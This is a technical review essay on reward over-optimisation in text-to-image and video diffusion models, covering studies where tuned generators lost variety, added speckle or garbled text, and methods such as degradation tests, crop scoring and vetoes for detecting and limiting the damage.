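*Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* reports better results with the last denoising step, which gave the best reward for the compute. In one experiment, its authors tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on an aesthetic predictor, using 45 prompts that each named a common animal. The images improved at first, but the generator eventually produced very similar high-scoring pictures. Tuning on HPSv2 made images more colourful and less photorealistic.

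A sharper encoder could not have prevented the loss of variety, because the reward model scores each image separately and cannot measure how much the images differ from one another. If one picture of a horse gets the highest possible score, a generator that produces it every time gets the highest possible average. Something outside the reward, such as a KL penalty, has to preserve variety.

Li, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Guided Latent Consistency Distillation*, describe a case in which fine texture itself deteriorated. They started from Stable Diffusion 2.1, which they ran for 50 denoising steps per image, and trained a faster model to produce an image in two to four. In each training step, the fast model receives a noisy latent and predicts the clean one in a single jump. The distillation loss makes its predictions from different noise levels agree. Li and colleagues added a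 reward for the decoded prediction:

loss = distillation loss − β · E[r(x, c)]

Here β sets the strength of the reward. (In the formula for the KL penalty, β has the opposite role, and a larger value holds the reward back.)

They trained separate models on CLIPScore, PickScore, ImageReward and HPSv2.1. The gradient from ImageReward produced high-frequency noise, a fine speckle that changes from one pixel to the next. For three of the rewards, they also trained a version that used an intermediate reward on latents. The table gives results for images made in four steps. The HPSv2.1 score is averaged over four categories of prompt. FID measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real photographs, so lower is better.

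| Training reward | HPSv2.1, direct | FID, direct | HPSv2.1, via latent reward | FID, via latent reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 20.2 | 19.1 | – | – |
| CLIPScore | 27.5 | 19.2 | – | – |
| PickScore | 29.1 | 22.0 | 24.0 | 16.3 |
| ImageReward | 31.7 | 42.7 | 26.9 | 17.2 |
| HPSv2.1 | 34.0 | 25.1 | 28.2 | 17.5 |

Training directly on ImageReward more than doubled FID and produced speckled images. HPSv2.1, a held-out metric in that run, still rose from 20.2 to 31.7, so a developer who checked only HPSv2.1 would have concluded that the images had greatly improved.

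Li and colleagues suspect that HPSv2.1 missed the noise because it resizes images, and the noise is harder to see in a smaller picture. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it. They recommend that future reward models leave out resizing altogether.

Shrinking the images doesn't explain why ImageReward's gradient produced the noise in the first place. HPSv2.1, PickScore and CLIPScore shrink images to the same size, but none of them caused similar noise when Li and colleagues made β extremely large. HPSv2.1 led to repeated objects and saturated colours, PickScore to muted colours, and CLIPScore to pictures with the words of the prompt written into them.

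In principle, the gradient can't push the generator towards a pattern that resizing removes completely, so either the speckle left a trace in the small image that ImageReward scored highly, or it was a side effect of other changes to the weights. The resizing method could matter, because some methods use only a fraction of the original pixels. The gradient then reaches those pixels and skips their neighbours, which could create speckle at full size. Smoothing the noise out of the tuned images and scoring them again with ImageReward would test whether it had been rewarding the noise. The score would fall sharply if it had, and would hardly change if the noise was an unseen feature.

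Li and colleagues removed the speckle with the intermediate reward, a model built on a new latent encoder, which they trained the way CLIP trains its image encoder. At each step of the main training, they took three latents: one from a real image, one from the fast model, and one from a slowly updated copy of the fast model. They adjusted the latent reward so that its preferences within each pair of these latents matched ImageReward's. The fast model then followed the gradient of the latent reward only.

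This changed several things at once. The gradient no longer passed through ImageReward, the resizing step or the decoder, and the reward kept adapting to the generator's current images. The generator was also optimised less, reaching an HPSv2.1 score of 26.9 instead of 31.7. Comparing it with an earlier checkpoint of the direct run, taken when the score was about 26.9, would show how much of the benefit came from optimising less.

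Human raters compared two of the directly trained models with their baselines on the HPSv2 test prompts. They preferred the HPSv2.1-trained model's four-step images to the original 50-step images in 57.1% of cases, and to images from the fast model trained without a reward in 69.0%. For the CLIPScore-trained model, the figures were 59.4% and 81.7%. Both rewards therefore improved the images overall. But although the HPSv2.1-trained model scored 6.5 points higher on HPSv2.1 than the CLIPScore-trained model, raters did not prefer it to the baselines more often.

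### A reward that reads latents

In *CORE*, Su, Han and colleagues (2026) found that a fixed reward model that reads latents directly can fail very quickly, even though avoiding decoding and resizing might be expected to preserve more detail. They tuned Wan2.1-T2V-1.3B, which generates short videos, so their results may not carry over exactly to still images. Their reward model takes features from an early layer of the generator, pools them into one vector and turns this into a score between 0 and 1. They trained it on pairs of preferred and rejected videos, using the Bradley-Terry formula, and then froze it.

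With no other constraint on the generator, the reward climbed to about 0.95 within roughly 20 updates. The videos began to blur around step 15, showed a grid-like pattern by step 24 and had collapsed by step 100.

Su and colleagues then added an anchor, the generator's original training loss on real videos, which slowed the damage. In the table, imaging quality and motion come from VBench, a benchmark for generated video. Motion is the percentage of videos with substantial movement. The last two columns give the frozen model's average scores for 256 real and 256 generated latents at one noise level.

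| Step | Reward | Imaging quality | Motion | Score, real videos | Score, generated videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.636 | 67.9 | 68.1 | 0.551 | 0.666 |
| 500 | 0.673 | 67.1 | 54.2 | 0.554 | 0.753 |
| 1,000 | 0.742 | 64.2 | 27.8 | 0.540 | 0.781 |

Motion declined much more than imaging quality did. A measure of whether the subject looks the same from frame to frame rose from 96.4 to 97.6, which is easy to achieve when little in the video moves.

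The size of the effect is uncertain because the paper's fixed-reward results differ from one another. In another result at step 500, imaging quality is 60.0 and motion is almost unchanged. A separate plot of anchored training shows no clear upward trend in the reward over 2,500 updates. The evidence is therefore stronger for the rapid collapse without an anchor than for the gradual decline with one.

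### Lost information or unfamiliar images

Su and colleagues attribute the collapse to what they call distributional escape, rather than to details that the reward model fails to detect. In their account, the generator moves to a region that the reward model's training data never covered. Scores in that region are extrapolations and can be high without justification.

An example shows how this differs from a lossy encoder. Suppose the encoder encodes some property z perfectly, and true quality is z(2 − z). The training videos all have z between 0 and 1, where quality rises with z, so a head that outputs z ranks every training pair correctly. If optimisation pushes z to 3, the score rises to three times its highest value in the training data, while quality drops from 1 to −3. A few labelled videos with z above 1 would reveal the mistake, and retraining the head could correct it because the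 encoder lost no information.

With a lossy encoder, more labels would not help, and the damage would have to come from correlation, a trade-off or drift.

Several findings in *CORE* support the escape explanation. On generated videos, the reward had a correlation of 0.54 with imaging quality, so it partly tracked quality across the ordinary range. In a fixed-reward run, real and generated videos formed almost completely separate groups in the reward model's features, with only 1.3% of a video's nearest neighbours coming from the other group. The generated videos clustered beyond the high-scoring end of the real ones, and nearly all the generated videos received high scores.

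Other findings leave room for a second cause. Before any tuning, the reward model already scored generated videos higher than real ones, at 0.666 against 0.551, and tuning widened the gap. The separation between the two groups also proves only that the features capture some difference between them. That difference could be in motion or a trace of the generator, and blur might contribute little to it.

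Noise may also remove information. The comparison of scores used latents at step 591 on a scale of 1,000, where the video has a weight of about 0.41 and random noise a weight of 0.59. Fine texture makes up a small part of a latent's variation, so noise hides it before it hides large shapes. A latent reward can therefore receive very little fine detail even when its input isn't resized.

Su and colleagues also built reward models from four different layers of the generator. The more strongly a reward model correlated with imaging quality, the more updates it lasted before motion fell below a set threshold. Correlations of 0.54, 0.43, 0.41 and 0.37 corresponded to 850, 510, 420 and 290 updates. Accuracy on human preference pairs predicted this order less well, because the reward model that failed first had the second-lowest accuracy. Four cases are very few, and changing the layer also changes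 the gradient's path. Still, the pattern suggests that what a reward model measures affects how soon it fails under optimisation, and that escape and missing information can act together.

The reward head uses features from the generator's own layers, so tuning can change those features as well as the videos. The average score of real videos barely changed in the anchored run, so this effect was probably small there, but it could have been larger in the run that collapsed.

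Some direct tests would help to separate the explanations:

- Blur the base model's videos by about as much as tuning did, and score them. If the score falls clearly, the reward model can detect blur in familiar videos.
- Take videos from late in training, restore only the lost detail, and score them again. An unchanged score points to an unseen feature. A lower score means that the reward model favours the damage, and a higher one means that the generator gave up detail to gain more reward elsewhere.
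- Collect human choices between late videos and retrain the scoring head with the encoder frozen. If the new head learns to penalise the damage, the encoder had kept the necessary information. If it can't, the information may be missing or hard to read.

The timing of the decline also helps tell the two explanations apart. Under escape, quality and reward should rise together at first and separate as the generator's outputs become less like the reward model's training data, whereas a feature the reward model can't see could start to decline at any point. The remedy in *CORE* resembles the last test because it keeps refitting the head to new videos, but it also changes the generator's objective, so its results can't show which explanation is right.

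Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, found a slower failure with a latent reward for still images. They trained their reward model, DiNa-LRM, on about 800,000 human comparisons, using the network of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. When they tuned the same generator on this reward, PickScore, their held-out metric, rose with the reward at first. In longer runs, PickScore stalled or fell, and the reward levelled off or fluctuated.

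By step 780 of one reinforcement-learning run, the image model was adding people to scenes whose prompts did not mention them. Its style had also drifted towards anime when the prompt did not ask for a realistic picture. Liu and colleagues noticed that the reward model, DiNa-LRM, tends to give higher scores to pictures with people in them, so the added people come from a feature that it detects and overvalues. The drift towards anime seems to have a similar cause, and neither change is a loss of detail.

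Liu and colleagues warn that latent rewards may give too little weight to pixel-level artifacts, which tuning could then amplify, but they did not measure this. In another of their results, DiNa-LRM agreed best with human choices when its input contained roughly 30% to 70% noise, and it did worse on nearly clean latents. This may be entirely because the network had learned to process noisy inputs. But if people's choices had depended heavily on fine detail, hiding much of it should have reduced that agreement. The result is therefore also consistent with human comparisons containing little information about small details.

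### Letters that improved under a text-only reward

A feature can also improve when the reward has no term for it. Zhu and colleagues tuned FLUX.1-dev using reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, and rewarded it only for text that the text-recognition model PP-OCRv5 could transcribe correctly. In their detection test, PP-OCRv5 had identified none of the malformed English letters. They then judged the form of the letters with their own detector, which was not used in this training run.

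On 314 English prompts, FLUX's score for letter structure, which is the proportion of characters without a structural flaw, rose from 0.672 to 0.976. Its agreement with the requested words rose from 0.336 to 0.602. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's structure score rose similarly, from 0.671 to 0.940. FLUX's gains were smaller on three other benchmarks, where it started between 0.875 and 0.929 and finished between 0.951 and 0.972.

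The detection test measured whether a reader reports malformed letters. The reader never does, but a malformed letter still lowers the reward if it changes the transcript. The reader may silently correct a slightly damaged letter, but it is more likely to misread or skip a badly mangled one. Training therefore favours letters that the reader transcribes correctly, and these also tend to be well formed.

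Zhu and colleagues also trained FLUX on their full reward, which directly penalises malformed strokes, and the structure score reached 0.988. Training with the ordinary reader had therefore produced about 96% of the total improvement. If anything, that figure understates the ordinary reader's share, because the full-reward model was trained and scored with the same detector.

The ordinary reader helped less where the remaining errors were subtler. Qwen-Image, a stronger generator, drew 6.7% of its Chinese characters with structural flaws before tuning. The reader-based reward reduced this to 4.7% and the full reward to 2.7%, so the reader-based reward achieved only half of the full reward's improvement. A good generator makes fewer errors bad enough to change a transcript, which leaves less for a reward correlated with legibility to correct. Chinese characters also have many strokes, and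 a reader can often recognise one that is slightly wrong.

Zhu and colleagues also report that training only on the text reward made the images less attractive and lowered their general quality, though they give no figures. The reward had no term for letter shape or for the look of the picture, yet letter shape improved and the look got worse. Correct text usually requires well-formed letters, but it can appear just as clearly in an ugly picture.

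## Production models tuned with rewards and judged by live voters

Zhu and colleagues' text-only reward improved lettering but made the rest of the picture worse. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) report the opposite problem in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*. When they tuned Ideogram 4, a generator with particularly good lettering, towards pictures that people prefer, its text got substantially worse. They also tuned FLUX.2-dev, a larger generator. Both models were already strong before tuning, and the study ends with votes from real users.

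### A reward trained on five million votes

Several members of the team work for Arena Intelligence, the company behind Arena, a website where people enter a prompt, compare images from two unnamed generators and vote for one. The team trained a new reward model on about 5 million of these votes, cast between April 2025 and June 2026 on images from more than 100 generators. They added a linear scoring head to Qwen3.6-27B, a vision-language model, and trained it with the Bradley-Terry formula. For comparison, they also ran the experiments with PickScore, which has a much smaller encoder and was trained on about a ninth as many choices.

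They tuned the generators with DiffusionNFT, a reinforcement-learning method, and added a weak KL penalty. For each update, the generator produced 24 images for each of 48 prompts, so the reward scored about 173,000 images over a run of 150 updates. Training images were 512 by 512 pixels and took 10 denoising steps, while evaluation images were 1024 by 1024 pixels and took about 50 steps.

This difference matters for small details. A face 64 pixels wide in an evaluation image would be only 32 pixels wide in a training image, and lettering 20 pixels high would shrink to 10. Even a reward model with a sharp encoder could not score detail that the generator draws only at the larger size. Tuning could still change that detail, because the generator uses the same weights at both sizes.

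Gemini 3.5 Flash, the main judge, compared each tuned model's images with the base model's on 1,000 prompts, seeing every pair in both orders. The tuned model earned one point for winning in both orders and half a point for winning in one, so an average of 0.5 means the two models are equally good. GPT-5.4 then judged the same images. The team tested five checkpoints from each run and reported the one that did best on these prompts, so all the results look slightly better than they should.

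### Preference rewards on their own

The table shows the win rates against the base models. "Arena" stands for the reward model trained on Arena votes.

| Generator | Reward | Arena, Gemini judge | Arena, GPT-5.4 judge | PickScore, Gemini judge | PickScore, GPT-5.4 judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev | preference only | 0.507 | 0.417 | 0.461 | 0.517 |
| FLUX.2-dev | with content checklist | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.577 | 0.537 |
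| FLUX.2-dev | with both checklists | 0.642 | 0.561 | 0.581 | 0.611 |
| Ideogram 4 | preference only | 0.266 | 0.285 | 0.334 | 0.403 |
| Ideogram 4 | with content checklist | 0.401 | 0.579 | 0.524 | 0.451 |
| Ideogram 4 | with both checklists | 0.553 | 0.623 | 0.537 | 0.525 |

When FLUX.2 was trained with only a preference reward, the reward kept rising while image quality soon levelled off and then fell. But the evidence that FLUX.2 became worse overall is mixed. Gemini rated the Arena-trained version about equal to the base model and the PickScore version worse, while GPT-5.4 ranked the two versions the other way round. On a separate set of 791 simpler prompts, preference-only training produced a win rate of 0.527. For Ideogram 4, both judges clearly preferred the base model, even though all the Ideogram runs in the table also included a reward for correct text.

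FLUX.2's clearest decline was in following the prompt. Under both preference rewards, its win rate for prompt faithfulness fell below 0.5 and kept falling. With the Arena reward, its win rate for aesthetic quality stayed at or above 0.5. Ban and colleagues explain that with a single score, gains in appearance can offset missing content, so the generator can raise its score while leaving out things the user requested.

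The content checklist addresses this problem. A language model breaks each prompt into about 18 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a mandala contains keys, and Qwen3.6-27B answers them for each image. The reward is the share of "yes" answers. When the team trained FLUX.2 on this checklist alone, its win rate fell to 0.37 under both judges. The sample images had washed-out detail and had lost requested scenery and styles. A reward that measures only content can therefore harm an image's look, just as a preference reward can harm its content.

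The other checklist penalises additions that the prompt rules out, such as scenery behind a logo that should have no background. It applies only to prompts that a language model classifies as strict. When the team applied it to every prompt, the win rate with the Arena reward fell from 0.642 to 0.605. In one example, a background that should have had some detail became flat white.

### Lost lettering and an audit of failures

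To protect Ideogram 4's lettering, the team had a vision-language model transcribe each image without seeing the prompt. Each phrase that the prompt asked for then received the score

0.5 · E + 0.3 · P + 0.2 · R

where E is 1 if the exact phrase appears in the transcript and 0 otherwise, P is a measure of approximate similarity, and R is the share of the phrase's tokens (roughly, words) that the transcript contains. Suppose a poster should read OPEN DAILY but the transcript has OPEN DALY. If P is 0.9, the score is 0 + 0.27 + 0.10 = 0.37. The usual text reward would still give 0.9.

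This reward strictly penalizes errors that reach the transcript, but a malformed letter that the reader silently corrects still earns full marks. It also excludes prompts that ask for no text, so it does nothing to stop gibberish in those images. The team reports that lettering originally got worse but gives no figures, so it is impossible to tell how much worse it got or whether the letters' form or spelling suffered more.

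For FLUX.2, the team examined 205 failures of the best model trained with a preference reward and both checklists, and found two recurring patterns. The model added garbled or unrequested text, such as meaningless strings on a napkin. It also drifted towards photographs when the prompt asked for another style. When asked for a picture in the style of the children's illustrator Elsa Beskow, the base model kept to that style, but the tuned model produced something close to a photograph.

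The reward model almost certainly detects the drift towards photographs, because it affects the whole picture. It probably scores photographic style too highly, much as DiNa-LRM did with people and anime. The garbled text is harder to classify. If writing had no effect on the reward, the text could have spread only indirectly, for instance by correlating with something that raises the reward. Once writing appeared, the reward didn't penalise malformed words enough.

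Malformed hands and small faces were not among the recurring patterns. That is mildly reassuring, but the audit can't rule out that hands and faces got worse, since reviewers may miss small defects and the base model may have made the same mistakes.

### Why a veto worked better than another reward

The team built one detector for each pattern, again using Qwen3.6-27B. The text detector checks whether an image is free of garbled, meaningless or unintentionally repeated text. The style detector compares the tuned model's image with one that the frozen base model made from the same prompt, and picks the one that looks more photographic. It applies only when the prompt requires a non-photographic style. The comparison helps because it is hard to judge from a single image whether an illustration has become too realistic.

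They tried two ways of using the detectors. One added a separate reward for passing the checks. The other was a one-sided veto on the preference reward. Let z be an image's preference score, normalised so that the batch average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, and let v be 1 if a detector finds a problem and 0 otherwise. The veto replaces z with

z − v · max(z, 0)

An attractive image with z = 1.5 drops to 0 if it contains gibberish, while an image with z = −0.5 stays at −0.5. A clean image keeps its score.

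With Gemini as the judge, the veto's win rate was 0.635 with the Arena reward and 0.571 with PickScore, compared with 0.526 and 0.419 for the additive version. The veto also did better in both comparisons with GPT-5.4 as the judge. Ban and colleagues argue that rewarding the generator for passing the detectors gives it a new target to exploit. For instance, it could satisfy the text detector by avoiding text even when the prompt asks for some.

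False alarms may be another reason. Suppose 5% of images fail a check, and the additive version normalises the result like the other rewards. The pass-or-fail result then has a standard deviation of √(0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 0.22, so failing lowers the normalised result by 1/0.22 ≈ 4.6 standard deviations. A false alarm could therefore outweigh almost any improvement in the picture. With the veto, a false alarm removes only the above-average part of the preference score.

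The detectors did not improve overall quality, however. The same recipe had a win rate of 0.635 with them and 0.642 without them, a statistically indistinguishable difference. The detectors did change the kind of comparison the model won. Clean text accounted for 9% of wins with the detectors and 3% without them, while the model without detectors won more often on composition. Averaging the trained weights of the two models raised the win rate to 0.660.

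### Silent votes or a lossy encoder

Ban and colleagues believe that preference rewards miss properties that are "sparse or weakly represented in pairwise votes". For the main failures in their study, this explanation is more convincing than the alternative, that the reward model's encoder loses the information.

The encoder used in the Arena reward model can probably detect much of the garbled text. The reward model and the text detector are both built from Qwen3.6-27B, and the detector, which had no training on human votes, worked well enough for the tuned generator to win more often on clean text. Signs of garbling must therefore have survived in many of the 512-pixel training images and in the original encoder's output, though the reward model could have lost them during preference training.

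This argument doesn't cover PickScore, whose encoder would shrink letters 10 pixels high in a 512-pixel image to about 4 pixels. It also doesn't cover subtle errors, because a detector that recognises a string of nonsense words may overlook a letter that lacks one stroke, as most general vision-language models did in Zhu and colleagues' test.

Another experiment suggests that a stronger encoder isn't enough to prevent reward hacking. In *Arena-T2I Hard*, Ban, Xie and colleagues (2026) tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on HPSv3, which uses a vision-language model. The HPSv3 score rose by 33%, while a checklist measure of faithfulness to the prompt fell by about 14%. When they tuned FLUX.1-dev on PickScore, which has a far weaker encoder, faithfulness fell by only 1.1%. The generators differ, so these results don't isolate the effect of the reward. Still, the failures included missing objects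 and wrong attributes, and a vision-language encoder usually preserves information about objects and their attributes.

Arena voters do respond to how faithfully a generator follows prompts, even if they often let other qualities outweigh it. *Arena-T2I Hard* compares 11 commercial generators and concludes that their Arena rank is a weak guide to how faithfully they follow complex prompts. Recraft V4, for example, ranked 29th on Arena despite having the fourth-best faithfulness score of the 11. But across all 11, the rank correlation between the two measures is about 0.65, so generators that voters prefer do tend to follow prompts better.

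Rarity also can't be the whole explanation with so many votes. If garbled text decided just one vote in a thousand, the data would still contain about 5,000 examples. More likely, voters overlook bad lettering, or forgive it when the rest of the picture is better. If so, more votes of the same kind would teach the reward model very little about lettering, though they could improve it in other ways. The tuned FLUX.2's win rate rose from 0.537 when the reward model was trained on about 10,000 votes to 0.607 with 100,000, 0.611 with 500,000 and 0.642 with the full set.

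The reward model may even have learned to favour some of the failures from the votes. Voters compared images from more than 100 generators of different ages and abilities. If the better generators more often produced photographic images or added signs and labels, a reward model could learn to associate those features with winning, even if voters chose the images for other reasons. Using votes between two images from the same generator would reduce this problem.

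Researchers could separate the explanations with a small experiment: erase only the garbled writing from a tuned model's images, then ask people to vote between the original and edited versions. If people showed no clear preference, the votes would contain no clear signal about the defect. If they preferred the clean version but the reward model scored both alike, retraining only the scoring head on those votes would test whether the encoder captures the defect.

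### What the live votes measured

The tuned models then competed against other generators on Arena. FLUX.2-dev's rating rose from 1133 to 1190 after training with the preference reward and both checklists, and the version with averaged weights reached 1202. Under the Elo formula, that version's 69-point lead over the base model corresponds to winning about 60% of votes between them. Ideogram 4 rose from 1204 to 1224, which corresponds to winning about 53% of votes against its base model. The new rating made it the highest-rated open model on Arena as of early September 2026.

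These gains show that the full recipe produced images that people like. They are weaker evidence that the images have no hidden damage, because Arena voters also supplied the data for the reward. If voters rarely notice bad lettering or distorted background faces, such faults will hardly affect the reward or the live rating. Voters' preference for attractive faces could likewise influence both.

The live test included only models trained with the checklists, so the evidence that preference rewards alone did harm comes from AI judges. These judges sometimes disagreed strongly. Ideogram 4 trained with the Arena reward and the content checklist had a win rate of 0.401 with Gemini as the judge and 0.579 with GPT-5.4.

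The study also covers only two generators and used one random seed for each run. Its confidence intervals reflect the choice of prompts but not variation between training runs. The large gap between the veto and the additive reward would probably remain if the models were trained again, but smaller differences might disappear.

### Separate rewards at other laboratories

*SenseNova-U1.5* (2026) also states that preference rewards alone are not enough for typography, because plausible images may still contain missing, duplicated or malformed text. *Seedream 2.0* (March 2025), from ByteDance, had already described separate reward models for agreement with the prompt, aesthetics and text, with the text reward applied only to prompts that involve text.

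These rewards differ in how they treat extra writing. *Mage-Flow* (2026) looks for each requested phrase and scores the best match, so unrelated gibberish elsewhere in the image costs nothing. SenseNova-U1.5 compares how often each unit of text should appear, g, with how often the text reader finds it, o:

R = Σ min(g, o) / Σ max(g, o)

If a poster should read OPEN DAILY but reads OPEN DAILY OPEN, counting by words gives a score of 2/3. The formula therefore penalises repeated or extra text if the reader transcribes it. *WeLM-Image* (2026) deals more directly with the problem seen in FLUX.2. It labels prompts for which writing would be out of place, and its reward penalises any visible text in those images. It also uses a separate reward model, trained for deformed shapes.

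*Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*, by Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), gives the most informative account of faces and hands. They used separate rewards for prompt agreement, aesthetics and portraits. The portrait reward checks for wrong numbers of fingers, distorted facial features and unnatural proportions. It also rewards facial attractiveness, so better anatomy and prettier faces raise the same score.

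Their annotation rules help explain why pairwise choices could contain little information about such errors. Annotators had to consider agreement with the prompt first, then structural distortion, then texture and beauty. Most images from strong generators had no obvious distortion, so the choice usually depended on texture and beauty. As generators improve, fewer comparisons will therefore show a reward model what a malformed hand looks like, even when annotators are told to look for one.

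Xu, Gao and colleagues also trained a reward model on scores for single images. Tuning with it produced pictures with finer texture and fewer artifacts than tuning with a reward model trained on pairs. They attribute this to the richer information in absolute scores. But the annotators who scored single images rated structural correctness as part of a separate "fidelity" score, so clearer instructions may explain some of the improvement. The published comparison consists of sample pictures, so it doesn't show how often artifacts occurred.

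The same team found a failure in image editing that votes are less likely to explain. Their vision-language reward could not reliably detect small changes in a person's facial identity, so they added a face-recognition model. The encoder may have lost these changes, or the later layers may not have used them. *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* (2025) also describes a special reward for preserving a person's face during editing. In Seedream 2.0, ByteDance's editing model had particular trouble preserving small faces, so its developers added a training loss based on a face-similarity model. But preserving a particular person's identity is a different task from drawing a plausible face.

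Seedream 2.0 describes a way to train a reward model on fine texture without asking people to compare images. The main generator produces images at a resolution of 512, and a second model enlarges them to 1024 and refines the detail. To train a reward model for the second model, the developers collected richly textured pictures and made degraded copies. The original always counted as the better image, so the training pairs favored texture even if ordinary voters would have overlooked it.

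ByteDance later also changed the reward model's architecture. *Seedream 3.0 Technical Report* (2025) reports that replacing CLIP with vision-language models and enlarging them from 1 billion to more than 20 billion parameters improved the reward model's performance. *Seedream 4.0* (2025) mentions tuning with human feedback but doesn't specify the rewards.

The Qwen model's Arena rating rose from 1115 to 1193 after tuning, a gain similar to FLUX.2's. Its developers combined several rewards and then trained a final model to imitate two specialised models, so the portrait reward's share of the gain is unknown. Having a separate portrait reward is also weak evidence that a general reward caused damage. A laboratory may add a portrait reward simply because its users make many portraits and the base model already drew hands badly.

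## How evaluators catch the damage

A generator's Arena rating can rise while the small faces and lettering in its images get worse, so developers who care about those details have to test them directly. Some tests need only the reward model and can reveal a weakness before training starts. Others compare the tuned generator with its base model, during training or afterwards.

### Damaging one feature by steps

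The degradation test extends a paired test to several levels of damage. Researchers take an image, make one feature worse in small steps without changing the rest, and score every version with the same prompt. They might blur a face with wider and wider filters, or delete strokes from a word one at a time. They then plot the score against the amount of damage and average the curves over many images.

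If people notice the damage but the reward model's score stays flat as the damage increases, the model does not detect that feature. If the score falls only after several steps, the test shows how severe the damage must be before it affects the score. A rising score is the most worrying result, because tuning would push the generator towards the damage.

The Bradley-Terry formula shows how far the reward score should fall. If 95% of people prefer the clean face to a blurred version, a reward model that matched them would score the clean face ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.9 points higher. A gap of 0.1 points predicts that only 52.5% of people would prefer the clean face.

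Recording the encoder's output at each step helps find the cause. If the output barely changes, the encoder has probably lost the detail. If the output changes clearly but the score doesn't, researchers can train a new scoring head on the damaged images to check whether the output contains usable information about the damage. They can also show annotators the clean and damaged versions, using the original instructions and display size. If the annotators choose at random, the reward model's training data probably contained little information about the damage.

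Mannering and colleagues come close to this design by scoring edited portraits, all with the caption "a photo of a face". But edits can leave traces of their own, so a degradation test needs a control, such as blurring a same-sized patch of wall.

*PRM-as-a-Judge* (2026) applies a related test to reward models that judge a robot's progress from camera images. It mixes random noise into the images, on a scale where 1 is pure noise. One reward model's average result fell from 0.83 without noise to 0.81 at level 0.05 and 0.75 at level 0.10, while scorers based on CLIP were not very sensitive to the noise. This tolerance is useful for judging a robot, because camera noise doesn't change what the robot did, but a reward model with the same tolerance would miss noise that an image generator added to its own images.

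The test covers only the kinds of damage researchers think of. A reward model may penalise a blurred face but not a sharp one with two rows of teeth.

### Sending an image through the encoder and back

The encoder round trip shows what might remain of a detail after encoding. Evaluators first save the resized image exactly as the reward model receives it, then enlarge it on a screen. If a person can't find a misplaced eye in that image, the encoder has at most a faint trace of it. In *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?*, Ge, Li and colleagues (2026) reconstructed these resized inputs exactly for three vision-language models.

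The second step is to pass the encoder's numbers to a decoder trained to turn them back into pictures. A diffusion decoder can produce many different pictures from the same numbers, so researchers could encode a picture of a normal hand and one of a hand with fused fingers, then decode each 20 times. If fused fingers appear much more often in the pictures decoded from the fused hand, the encoder preserved information that distinguishes the two hands.

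If the decoded images in both sets show normal hands, either the encoder lost the flaw or the decoder can't draw it. Training the decoder on flawed images as well makes the second explanation less likely. The test should use the encoder from the finished reward model, not the original one. Even if the decoded images do show the flaw, that doesn't prove the scoring head uses it.

### Scoring crops at full resolution

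A developer can also cut faces, hands and text out of the full-size image and score each crop separately. This also works during training, since a detector can find the regions automatically. Very tight crops can be hard to judge, so Burgess and colleagues added a margin of 15% on each side for whole people, 25% for faces and 50% for hands.

Cropping improved some reward models' judgements of faces, but a crop removes the background, enlarges the region and may supply pixels that the model had not received. Ge and colleagues separated these effects using questions that a model answered wrongly from the whole image but correctly after a zoom. They cropped the same region from the shrunken image and enlarged it, which added no new information.

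When the shrunken image had 17 times fewer pixels than the original, enlarging the relevant region fixed 47% to 73% of the errors, while enlarging a random region fixed only 1% to 3%. So the models had often received the evidence but could use it only when it was larger. Fixing 23% to 50% of the errors, depending on the benchmark, required pixels from the original.

A 1024-pixel image has about 21 times as many pixels as a 224-pixel input, so PickScore's resizing is similarly severe. Ge and colleagues tested questions about objects and text, so their percentages may not apply to reward scores for malformed hands, but their method does. Researchers can score one crop from the resized image and another from the original. If the flaw lowers the score in both crops, the encoder received the pixels it needed. If the flaw lowers the score only in the crop from the original, resizing probably removed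 the evidence.

Enlarging a crop helps only up to a point. Ge and colleagues found that answers about objects improved until the crop was 6 to 12 times as wide and high as the region had been in the shrunken image. Answers about text stopped improving by 4 times the width and height, and larger crops made them worse.

Crop scores can also miss the worst damage. Suppose a base model draws 100 faces and ruins 10, and a face detector finds all 100. The tuned model ruins 20 out of 100, but 15 of those are too distorted for the detector to recognise as faces. Only 5 of the 85 detected faces are ruined, so the rate appears to fall from 10% to 6%. The developer should therefore track how many faces the detector finds. Crops can also miss errors in the whole figure, such as a third arm.

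### Comparing the same prompt and seed

A seed fixes the starting noise, so the base and tuned models often produce similar compositions from the same prompt and seed, at least early in tuning. Evaluators can then compare each face with its counterpart and count how many changed from good to bad and how many from bad to good. Bhatnagar's study of the Flow-GRPO model used this design to count correct images. Evaluators should see the images in random order, without knowing which model made each one.

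*GRPO-Guard* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) compared a base model with an over-optimised one by having each predict the finished image at individual denoising steps. At the noisy early steps, the over-optimised model drew only the main subjects in a simple layout. At the late steps, it could no longer refine fine detail, and it left noise in the finished picture. These observations come from sample images, so they don't show how common each problem was.

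Evaluators need to compare images from several seeds per prompt to detect a loss of variety. When Wang and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore with the existing Flow-GRPO method, different seeds produced nearly identical faces, though each face could look fine on its own.

### Held-out metrics with the same blind spot

Developers often track a held-out metric to check that a rising reward reflects a real improvement. But if that metric is computed from the output of the reward model's encoder, it can't distinguish images that the encoder maps to the same output, however the metric was trained. A metric with a different encoder can still miss the same details as the reward model if both resize images in the same way, and it can share the reward model's preferences if both learned from similar human choices.

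Wang and colleagues measured over-optimisation with a composite "gold" score. They divided the HPSv2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward scores by the base model's score on each, then averaged the three ratios. The table shows their Flow-GRPO runs with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

| Training reward | Training reward, before → after | HPSv2 | ImageReward | UnifiedReward | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
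| none (base model) | – | 0.293 | 1.06 | 3.31 | 1.00 |
| object checks (GenEval) | 0.63 → 0.94 | 0.236 | 0.85 | 3.05 | 0.84 |
| text reader | 0.58 → 0.94 | 0.274 | 0.82 | 3.07 | 0.88 |
| PickScore | 21.5 → 23.1 | 0.329 | 1.40 | 3.46 | 1.16 |

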